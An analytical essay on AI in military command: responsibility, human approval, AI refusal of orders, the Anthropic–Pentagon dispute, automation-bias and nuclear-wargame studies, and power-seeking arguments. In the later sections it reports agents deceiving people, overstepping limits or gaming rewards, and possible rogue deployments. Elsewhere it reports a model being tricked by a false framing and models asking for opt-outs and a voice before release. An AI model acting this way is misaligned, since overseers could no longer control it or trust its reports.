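In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler rejects the idea that AI inherently creates a responsibility gap. If a gap appears, he argues, an institution has chosen it or been careless. He points to the US Navy, where a captain can lose her command over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. Officers who delegate a task to a machine likewise remain responsible for it. If they could not reliably understand how the machine would behave, they should not have used it, so its unpredictability is a reason to blame them rather than excuse them.

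Holding the person who appointed the AI responsible is a good answer where the appointment was reckless. It is less convincing for a general who tests a system for a year, sets sensible limits and still sees it order a disastrous attack. The armed forces can remove her without proving much about her state of mind, but a criminal court would usually need to find knowledge or fault. Whether this leaves a gap in responsibility depends on why people are held responsible. If it is enough that someone explains what happened, resigns and ensures that the victims are compensated, the general and the state can do all of that. If each wrongful death requires a guilty person, sometimes there will be none under an AI commander, but the same is true when a human commander makes an honest mistake.

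Making one officer liable for everything may also be unfair if she knows too little about the system to judge its recommendations, even if she has signed a form accepting responsibility. An article on The Cove, a professional discussion site for the Australian Army, describes a commander with ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner country's model. Commanders in this position did not build or review the system and cannot fully audit it, but they are still responsible for the strike under Australian law. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard for their decisions.

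### Records and human approval

Good records would make blame easier to assign. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a continuous archive of a system's actions, the sequence of its decisions and its operators' inputs. Filler thinks such records could make AI easier to examine than officers under stress, whose reasons are often obscure. But he distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an output was produced, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. The archive would be most useful for proving what a human superior knew. If it showed the AI had sent the brigadier eleven reports of looting, she would struggle to claim she could not have known.

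Practice seems to lag behind this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

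Even perfect records come too late to help the victims. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, focuses on the seconds before a human can intervene. If a system acts by default while a person reviews its actions more slowly, the commander is held responsible for a decision she never made. Checking each step separately is not enough, because steps that look harmless can add up to an attack.

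Oktenli proposes a mechanism outside the AI to check its actions. Before a high-stakes action, the mechanism would make the system wait for a set time and then abort unless the system had authority to proceed. A drone could move to a better position on its own, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a human's explicit approval.

This works well for weapons but creates a trade-off for command. If a human must approve every order that could kill, she is in command and the AI is drafting her orders. If she approves only general instructions, the AI has more real authority, but she can foresee less of what it will do. A general faces the same trade-off with a human colonel, but the colonel can be held accountable for the decisions left to him.

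### Whether an AI should refuse orders

Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier who obeyed such an order cannot use obedience as a defence, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. An Israeli case shows how much individual refusals can matter. In October 1956 border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers who were returning home, unaware of a new curfew. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order to shoot curfew-breakers, but several told their men to hold fire. An Israeli court later convicted men who had carried out the killings, and compared the unlawfulness of such an order to a black flag flying above it.

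If copies of one AI had commanded all those units, they would probably have responded alike, and the order would have either failed or succeeded everywhere. A ruler who plans a massacre or a coup needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Software that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle, which is a strong reason to want a military AI that can refuse.

A mistaken refusal can also get people killed, for instance if the AI withholds artillery fire that surrounded troops have called for. The risk of a court martial discourages soldiers from refusing orders frivolously, but an AI faces no such punishment. An enemy might also trick an AI into refusing a lawful order by persuading it that the order was a crime. Oktenli describes a similar deception in a cyberattack revealed in November 2025, in which the attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised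 defensive exercise. The test of manifest unlawfulness is also meant for people who can see what is in front of them, and an AI that receives only coordinates may not know that the people there are unarmed.

A narrow rule would answer some of these objections. The AI would decline to give an order only in clear cases, say so at once, and pass the decision to a named officer with its reasons. It would not deceive anyone or sabotage the operation. The officer could give the order herself and answer for it, and her human subordinates could still refuse. The rule would protect better against errors than against a coup, because a determined ruler could appoint an officer who overrode every refusal.

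### Anthropic and the defence department

In 2026 a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, raised the question of who should set the limits on a military AI. The defence department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic demanded assurances that the government would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) that the government rejected any restrictions.

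In late February and early March, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military matters. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures and calls the government's record in support of them "slim".

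Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation rested on two statutes. In August the California court found the designation under one statute invalid and held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California case centred on the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, whereas the law before the appeals court covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent.

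Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November the court had not decided. Unless it rules otherwise, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under the statute the appeals court considered, while the California court's injunction still blocks the broader designation.

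The appeals court's reasons bear on whether an AI would obey orders. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

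A refusal that comes from training can therefore count as a risk the developer created. Taken literally, this reasoning would apply to refusing to help with a massacre as well as refusing to answer a researcher. It depends on Claude being a product that its maker can influence, and does not imply that Claude wants a say over military operations.

The department has a reasonable argument about authority. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. Commanders answer to an elected government for their operations, unlike a company's managers. But a company that declines in advance to sell its model for a particular use is not commanding anyone. A planner who knows before an operation that a model will not select targets can use another system, but one who finds out during an air raid may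 lose a crew. This is a reason to settle the developer's limits in the contract, test for them before deployment, and prevent the developer from changing the model's behaviour during operations.

The White House memorandum goes further in the department's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant limited waivers. The memorandum also requires military AI to comply with applicable law, so the government could still approve a rule that a system must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Congress would be the best body to write such a rule, because then neither the developer nor the commanders it restrains would control its content.

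### What armed forces have tried and ruled out

The closest known example of an AI commander worked only in simulations. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built a virtual commander for computer war games. It was meant to stand in for senior officers, who are seldom available for large simulated exercises, and it reportedly made the top-level decisions without human intervention. The researchers modelled it on an experienced officer and limited its memory so that it would forget as people do. It had none of the legal elements of command, since no soldier had a duty to obey it and nobody answered to a court for its mistakes.

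In the United States, even a command devoted to autonomous systems would have a human at its head. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Hegseth's plan of September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The Senate would have to confirm the four-star officer in charge. The command is still a proposal, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the work by early December.

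Policy on AI agents is less developed. Just Security warns that people often confuse the emerging idea of "agentic warfare" with several kinds of autonomous weapon. The White House memorandum requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, so an agent could carry out tasks for a commander but could not hold a position in the chain. The memorandum does not specify which tasks commanders may delegate. Annett and Giordano suggest giving systems more freedom to gather intelligence, but requiring immediate human evaluation and approval when the systems designate or engage targets. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 also sets out principles, but The Cove's article criticises it for not yet defining a standard for commanders who act on AI recommendations.

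Governments have been clearest about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 pledge is broader, because "informing" includes the warnings on which a president would act. The 2024 wording would allow software to report an incoming attack without any human check, as long as a person then decided how to respond. Neither statement is a treaty, and other states would find it very hard to verify what a country's warning software does.

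One American safeguard has also become less certain. In 2024 the Biden administration issued guidance that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

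## How AI advisers influence military decisions without rank

Rules about the chain of command determine who may give an order, but they have much less effect on the software that prepares the order for signature. Armed forces already rely heavily on such software. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe Maven, an American system that combines sensor data and identifies possible targets. Using Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

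The Maven targeting software has no authority over anyone. Its influence depends on how often a commander would have decided differently if its advice had been different. It has no influence on a commander who would have struck the same building whatever the screen showed. If she would have struck whichever building was at the top of the list, the software in effect chose the target, even though she gave the order.

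### One decision in a headquarters

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson describes how large staffs in military headquarters work out what the enemy is doing, track their own forces, recommend courses of action to the commander, and then issue her orders and follow them up. He expects AI to matter most in producing intelligence and recommendations.

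Suppose a division has to decide what to do about a column of vehicles heading for a town on the front line. The software combines drone video, radar and intercepted radio traffic, and labels the column a military supply convoy. The officers see the label but not the four hours of video behind it. If the program has mistaken buses for army lorries, or has left out a report of refugees because it rated the source as unreliable, the officers will base their decisions on false or incomplete information.

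A language model then drafts three options: shell the trucks at a crossroads, bomb a bridge ahead of them, or send infantry to block the road. The commander can ask for others, but she has to think of them herself. She might have preferred to let a drone follow the trucks to their depot if that option had been on the list.

Next, the program ranks the options, perhaps by trucks destroyed, expected losses and time needed. Somebody chose these measures and weighted them months ago, and the ranking may give no value to a bridge that the division will need next week. Simpson uses AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to show how much this choice can matter. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would take a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a large one. The margin matters little in a board game, but a commander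 may care a great deal how much of her division survives.

The software also estimates that the trucks will reach the town in twelve minutes. Preparing the options has taken two of those minutes and the aircraft need six, so the commander has four left to decide. If the estimate is ten minutes too short, she gives up the chance to send someone to look.

Suppose an officer approves an air strike that an AI program recommended. The log may show only that she approved it at 02:06. To find out how much of the decision was hers, an investigator would also need to know which options the program discarded, what weights it used, which reports it left out and how long she spent looking at the recommendation. She would be legally responsible for the strike in any case.

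### What an officer can check in 36 seconds

If the software sends an officer 100 recommendations an hour, she has at most 36 seconds for each. In that time she can check that the coordinates match the building on the screen, that the building is not on the list of protected sites, and that the last sighting is recent. She may also see whether two sensors agree. She cannot find out who else is inside, whether two reports came from the same informant, or why the system linked a phone to a fighter.

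If a proper review takes ten minutes, one officer could do six an hour, so reviewing all 100 recommendations in an hour would take seventeen officers. She could instead spend ten seconds on each recommendation to pick out the doubtful ones, which would take about 17 minutes and leave time for four full reviews. But that only works if the bad recommendations look doubtful within ten seconds.

If an officer reviews 100 AI recommendations an hour, of which five are wrong, and she catches two, she still approves three wrong ones every hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. An officer who approved everything would be right 95% of the time, which might look like good judgement in her annual report.

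The best-known controversy about hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targeting recommendations in Gaza. According to early reports, officers had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted. If so, the commanders made a large part of the decision before officers saw any names. Lowering the required confidence puts more names on the list, including more wrong ones, and the officers who approve them may not notice the change.

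### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely too much on automated advice. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because no alarm went off. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a program's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

Kahn and colleagues looked for both among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries,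 all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give 14% and 23%, apparently on a different count, but the ratio is similar.) It made almost no difference to the cadets whether the advice came from an AI or a human. The adviser's description mattered more. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the public still followed the AI's wrong advice in 9% of trials.

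Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their training may be the reason. Part of the difference may simply reflect skill at the task. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance, so the public had less reason to stick to its first answers. The cadets' attention to testing is sensible if the descriptions are honest, but in a headquarters they often come from the supplier or the office that bought the system. In the experiment, the descriptions also didn't indicate whether a particular piece of advice was right.

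People who know a little about AI may be more prone to automation bias than people who know nothing about it. The comparison group came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with some knowledge showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice. Reliable software can also increase the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

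The evidence from serving officers is thinner. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team on a course for theatre army staff asked for a plan from Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, yet one still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

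In another exercise that month, army strategists in training drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They never mentioned Taiwan, and the software did not prompt them to. Their human instructor noticed the omission. But their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they were not simply following it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one might well notice a shortage of resources, but it would not necessarily prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one sees.

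Too little trust in automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information.

Commanders will find it hardest to judge advice that looks wrong but may be brilliant. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it calculated a human player had a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing. The move shocked expert commentators, and later analysis suggested that it had won the game. Simpson argues that military AI will sometimes recommend similar moves, and that much of its advantage will come from them. To keep that advantage, a commander has to accept some surprising recommendations, but accepting all of them would mean no longer catching the mistakes.

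Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that such brilliance will appear, because current AI depends on past patterns and war keeps producing unprecedented situations. Whether it appears depends largely on whether a system can practise. A later version of AlphaGo learned by playing itself 4.9 million times under the exact rules of Go, but nobody can write down the exact rules of a war. Surprising advice about a well-understood problem, such as routing supply trucks, therefore deserves more trust than surprising advice about how an enemy government will react.

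### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but hid their scores, which ran from −95 to 1,000, with the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon at 450.

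At least one side reached 450 or more in 95% of the games. Payne reports this as tactical nuclear use, but the figure probably includes some cases where no model chose to use a weapon. Two of the steps above 450 are threats, one of them to destroy major cities. The simulation also included accidents, which gave a nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps higher than the model had chosen.

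All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen, and Gemini chose it once. None of the models picked any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing. Only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest action in each game was 175, which stands for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it was 900. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story. Headquarters software would constantly work under deadlines, and a model that seemed cautious in an unhurried test could behave differently there.

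In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at CSIS and Scale AI tested AI models as advisers rather than leaders. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and asked them to recommend an action to a named country. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Less than 2% of any model's answers recommended using them.

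The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked the same question twice could therefore bring her commander two quite different recommendations. Models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account.

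Even the language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose the last move in a game against a country without nuclear weapons. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In a version where the model's side was already winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

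Earlier studies found similar problems in older models. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models each played eight countries in scenarios that began neutrally, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

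### Whether the games predict real advice

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the recent tests, and its results differ enormously.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a country in a single written scenario | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | 64% of its games, counting the highest threats |
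| Touchent | Choose the last move when only its side has nuclear weapons | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

Repetition explains part of the gap. In Payne's tournament, the two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in 47% of games. That is still far below 95%, so the design of the games must account for much of the rest.

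Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and territory usually decided the winner. In some prompts Payne warned that backing down would drive allies away, and in one he told both sides that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Touchent went further and deliberately made a launch the winning move, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent also told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians. A model that launches under such rules may be doing so only because the rules reward it.

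Models also behaved differently under the same rules. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself for forty turns. One side slowly lost territory throughout, but neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini escalated quickly in the same scenario.

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people face the same choices, so it is also unclear whether generals under Payne's rules would have used fewer nuclear weapons. Nobody dies in a wargame, whether a person or a model is choosing, and human players know this. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, also lacks a human comparison and proposes having policy students or experts play the identical game. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is similarly cautious, because models' behaviour in games reflects their training,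 instructions and prompts.

A real adviser would have documents and tools, and could propose options outside a fixed menu. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Some models refuse to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly, but Touchent got answers from them by presenting the decision as a move in a board game. An ordinary commercial model might therefore decline to answer in a real crisis, though a military customer could ask for a version that would answer.

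The rates of nuclear use are therefore poor predictors of what a model would recommend in a headquarters, and the instability of the advice is a better guide. In each recent test, the advice changed with something other than the military situation, such as the language or a second attempt. A headquarters cannot avoid this, because someone has to word the question and decide how often to ask it.

### Approval, built-in intent and competing advisers

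The usual safeguard is for a human officer to approve each lethal action, which gives her a chance to stop an obvious mistake, such as a strike on a hospital. The main objection is that approval comes too late. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano point out that algorithms may already have positioned forces and set priorities by the time a strike reaches the officer for approval. She can still refuse, but the strike may by then be the least bad option left. If she had to approve every earlier step as well, the system would lose most of its speed.

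Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation should achieve and why, into the software in advance. Such a statement lets subordinates adapt when the plan fails. They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(*f*), in which lasting elements such as the mission's purpose have low frequencies and quick reactions to events have high ones. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part to produce the system's actual behaviour, S(*f*). If the weighting works as it does in signal processing, S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*). For a group of drones, the aim of keeping a bridge intact might have a weight of 1 everywhere, while the tendency to chase a retreating truck might have a weight of 0.9 in open country and 0.2 near the bridge.

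Annett and Giordano only sketch the proposal and report no trial of it. Its greatest weakness is that a statement of intent relies on subordinates to understand much that the commander never wrote down, and software may not. A captain ordered to stop a convoy knows not to stop it if it turns out to be carrying refugees. The models above respond strongly to wording, so software might follow a seemingly clear statement in a way the commander would never accept, and repeat the mistake many times before anyone noticed. Precise limits are more promising. A ban on strikes within 500 metres of a hospital leaves little to interpret, and engineers can test it on thousands of cases in advance, though it still depends on an accurate list of hospitals.

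Another option is to consult several systems. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* suggests that models with different tendencies could check one another, much as members of a diverse team of diplomats do. If two systems each overlook 10% of wrongly identified targets and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those targets will get past both. But if both rely on the same misleading drone video, the second system adds little except false confirmation.

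Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. Most models answer many questions about escalation inconsistently, so two models' answers may differ no more than one model's would if it were asked twice. A headquarters could start by putting each important question to the same model several times, which takes little effort, and treating varied answers as a warning. Consistent answers would not prove that the advice was good, however. In the escalation scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used, Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

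When planning takes hours or days, officers can guard against anchoring by forming their own view before they consult the software, as Wilcox and Metcalf recommend. If the staff recorded that first view and the final decision, they could count how often the software's advice changed the decision and assess whether the changes were improvements. An officer with 36 seconds per target has no time for this, so a commander who wants such a check has to reduce the number of recommendations or assign more people to review them.

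## Whether AI systems seek political influence, and by what routes

In Payne's simulations, language models played national leaders and threatened each other with nuclear war. The games show how models may behave once somebody has put them in charge, but not whether a model would seek that role.

An AI system seeks influence if it has a stable disposition to gain it, even when nobody has told it to. A system does not meet this definition merely by delivering a scripted statement (as Diella may have done when it complained to parliament of hurt feelings), playing a role that a user has given it, or gaining influence as a side effect of doing its job.

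Suppose a city council uses an AI agent to shorten the queue for parking permits, and the agent requests access to the register of residents. It may need to check addresses. To test this, the council's engineers could supply the addresses in another form and see whether the agent still requests the register. They could then give it a different job and see whether it tries to widen its access again. An agent that kept collecting permissions whatever its job would be seeking influence, even if it valued them only for finishing later work. Its aims would be political if it also tried to change binding collective decisions, such as the council's rule on who can have a permit.

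### The argument that capable systems will seek power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. For example, a chess robot cannot win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody programmed it to care about survival.

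*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two claims that together make the prospect of AI systems seeking political influence worrying. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with many different final goals will probably pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

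The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned these ideas into a longer argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave each step a rough probability of coming true by 2070, assuming that the steps before it do:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and act on them (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that have this flaw but still look attractive to use (40%).
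- Some of the flawed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars (65%).
- The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of these figures is about 5%. It is sensitive to the less certain steps. Raising both 40% estimates to 60%, for example, gives nearly 12%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

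Developers have largely answered the old objection to the first step, that language models only produce text, by connecting the models to tools. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents can now finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that the results are easy to check. The theory also treats an agent as consistently maximising one set of preferences, and real agents may be much less consistent. But an agent doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences to have a use for power, since even one that works towards a target for only a week has a reason to keep its access for that week.

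Commercial incentives could produce ambitious AI systems even though companies earn money from obedient tools. A customer who hands over a week's work wants a system that gets around obstacles without asking for help each time. It may be difficult to train that persistence without also training some tendency to get around the limits that people have set.

Carlsmith's argument also relies on power being useful for most goals, a claim philosophers have recently examined. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would favour choices that leave less to chance and that preserve its desires, but he did not find a general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Critics reply that some of his models leave out what makes resources useful: an agent can gather them now and use them later.

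Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models such sequences as decision trees. An agent's final goals are a utility function *u*, which gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. If the agent reaches a point *t* in the tree, the lotteries it can still choose from there form a set *L*(*t*), where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The value of reaching *t* is the expected utility of the best lottery in that set:

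*u*(*t*) = max *u*(*l*), for *l* in *L*(*t*)

If one position offers every option that another does, it is at least as good as the other for any goal. Power in this sense means having more options. Suppose one post would let an agent bring about any of nine outcomes, while another would lead only to a different, tenth outcome. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the first post is the better choice nine times out of ten.

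However, Tarsney also proves that many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Control of a national budget and control of the police each allow things the other does not, so the theory cannot predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, because someone who can bring about any outcome would gain nothing by choosing another position. The theory is a weak guide to ordinary politics, where nobody has that chance.

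An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents to want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that they would.

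Defenders can reply that Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only some agents to be so ruthless, not most. An agent could seek political influence with even less ruthlessness, for example by quietly favouring ministers who gave it wider access, which would be very far from disempowering humanity. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against predictions of catastrophe but much weaker against the possibility of modest political meddling.

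The disagreement about how hard it is to build systems without this flaw is partly about examples. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

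GPT-4o's answer shows that the model understands the moral objection, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a difficult task. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Such cheating is very different from wanting to govern, but most of these agents could presumably have explained why it was wrong.

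The usual reason to doubt that a power-seeking system would succeed is that people would notice and shut it down, and for now this seems right. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to stop them. METR expected this protection to weaken substantially within months. The assessment was not fully independent, because the companies could withdraw without explanation and remove confidential details.

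Some philosophers doubt that a future without human control would be a catastrophe if wiser beings took over. Even if they are right, the people alive at the time would have lost their say in how they are governed, and most would object.

### What models ask for when developers interview them

Since 2025 Anthropic has published welfare assessments of some of its models, examining whether they might have interests and what they appear to prefer. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, these included interviews by Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible moral status of AI. When asked whether it wanted to be released, the model often asked for further welfare testing, ways to opt out of some interactions, and independent representation before it would give an unqualified yes. Anthropic interviewed copies of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026, and their requests included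 some form of memory and a voice in decisions.

The models' requests for representation concerned their own treatment, not taxes or defence. They were political in a modest sense, like a hospital patient's request for an advocate. Whether such requests give a model any claim to representation is a separate question.

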